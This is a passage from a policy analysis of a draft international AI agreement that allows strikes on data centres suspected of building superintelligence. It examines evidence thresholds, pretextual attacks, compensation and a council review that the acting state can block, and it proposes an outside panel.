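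"Credible evidence" is one of the vague conditions. The draft sets no minimum probability, and a government that fears extinction might accept a very low one. Suppose it puts the harm from a rival's superintelligence at 1,000 and the harm from attacking an innocent data centre at 10. An attack would seem worthwhile if the threat had more than about a 1 percent chance of being real. At that level of certainty, about 99 out of 100 attacks would hit innocent sites. If the government instead put the harm from a mistaken attack at 200 because it might start a war, it would need to be about 17 percent sure.

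The draft also makes force easier to justify by treating even an unauthorised run 3 percent above the training limit as an attempt to build superintelligence. An accuser would therefore need evidence only of the extra computation, not of a plan to build superintelligence. The requirements of necessity and proportionality should still rule out bombing a site over a 3 percent excess, but the state using force would be the first to judge whether it had met them.

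The ban on pretexts also has a gap, because a government that wanted to weaken its rival's economy or army could destroy the same data centres that an honest government would attack to prevent superintelligence. It could list the targets accurately in its public statement and leave out the real reason. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so a site with 100,000 would contain chips worth about $3.1 billion. The rival would also lose the use of those chips for months.

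Compensation could make such an attack less attractive. If inspectors later found that the site had complied, the attacker would pay to replace what it had destroyed. This might deter a government that only wanted to delay its rival, unless the delay was worth more to it than the payment. It probably wouldn't deter one that honestly feared extinction, because $3.1 billion would seem a small price.

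Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent for protective actions. The strikes also show that using force before investigators have finished can make their work harder. On 18 October that year, the IAEA had no information on the status of Iran's enriched uranium, partly because Iran had restricted inspectors' access after the attacks. Bombing a data centre could also destroy the logs needed to check the accusation. Unless a catastrophe is hours away, the acting state should first let inspectors copy the records or, if the host refuses them entry, cut the site's power instead of destroying its computers.

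### A review that one state can block

Under the draft, the executive council must review every protective action. If it finds that an action was not necessary, proportionate or properly targeted, it may call for sanctions, more monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware. But the council acts by consensus, and nothing excludes the acting state from the decision.

| Who acts | Against whom | Who could block a finding of misuse |
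|---|---|---|
| United States | China | United States |
| China | United States | China |
| United States | India | United States |
| India | China | United States or China |

As with challenge inspections, the consensus rule would protect the United States and China but not India, so the review would mainly restrain countries outside the council.

A deadlock would also leave the target's rights unclear. The draft bars members from responding with reprisals or sanctions to a protective action that meets its conditions. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, it could claim this protection, while China could argue that the attack was disproportionate and that it was therefore free to respond. Either country could block a finding in the other's favour. Each would then act on its own reading of the agreement, as governments have done over the sanctions on Iran, but in this case an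 armed attack would already have taken place.

Even stopping a protective action could be difficult, because the acting state could block the required certification. The action must end once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased, but the draft does not say which body would certify this. The acting state could withhold its consent in the council or veto the decision in the technical body.

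Reversing the default, as snapback did, would not solve the problem. Suppose the ban on reprisals lapsed after 14 days unless the council confirmed that the attack was justified. If the United States attacked, China could withhold confirmation, however strong the evidence. Because the council's only two members are the attacker and the target, any default rule lets one of them decide.

A review could still be useful without a verdict. The acting state would have to present its evidence, and the council could invite other governments to its discussions. If the technical body could examine the site and publish the facts without a veto, those governments would learn whether the site had contained 100,000 chips or 1,000, and whether any surviving logs showed a prohibited run. They could use that information when deciding whether to join sanctions or believe the next accusation.

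A verdict would require judges from outside the dispute. For example, a panel of five members chosen by lot from uninvolved countries could decide by majority whether the action met the draft's conditions. The United States and China might refuse to join an agreement that let others judge their use of force. But they might accept a panel that could not give either of them orders and would decide only whether the ban on reprisals applied. If the panel ruled against an attack, the target and its allies could impose sanctions on the attacker without breaking the agreement.
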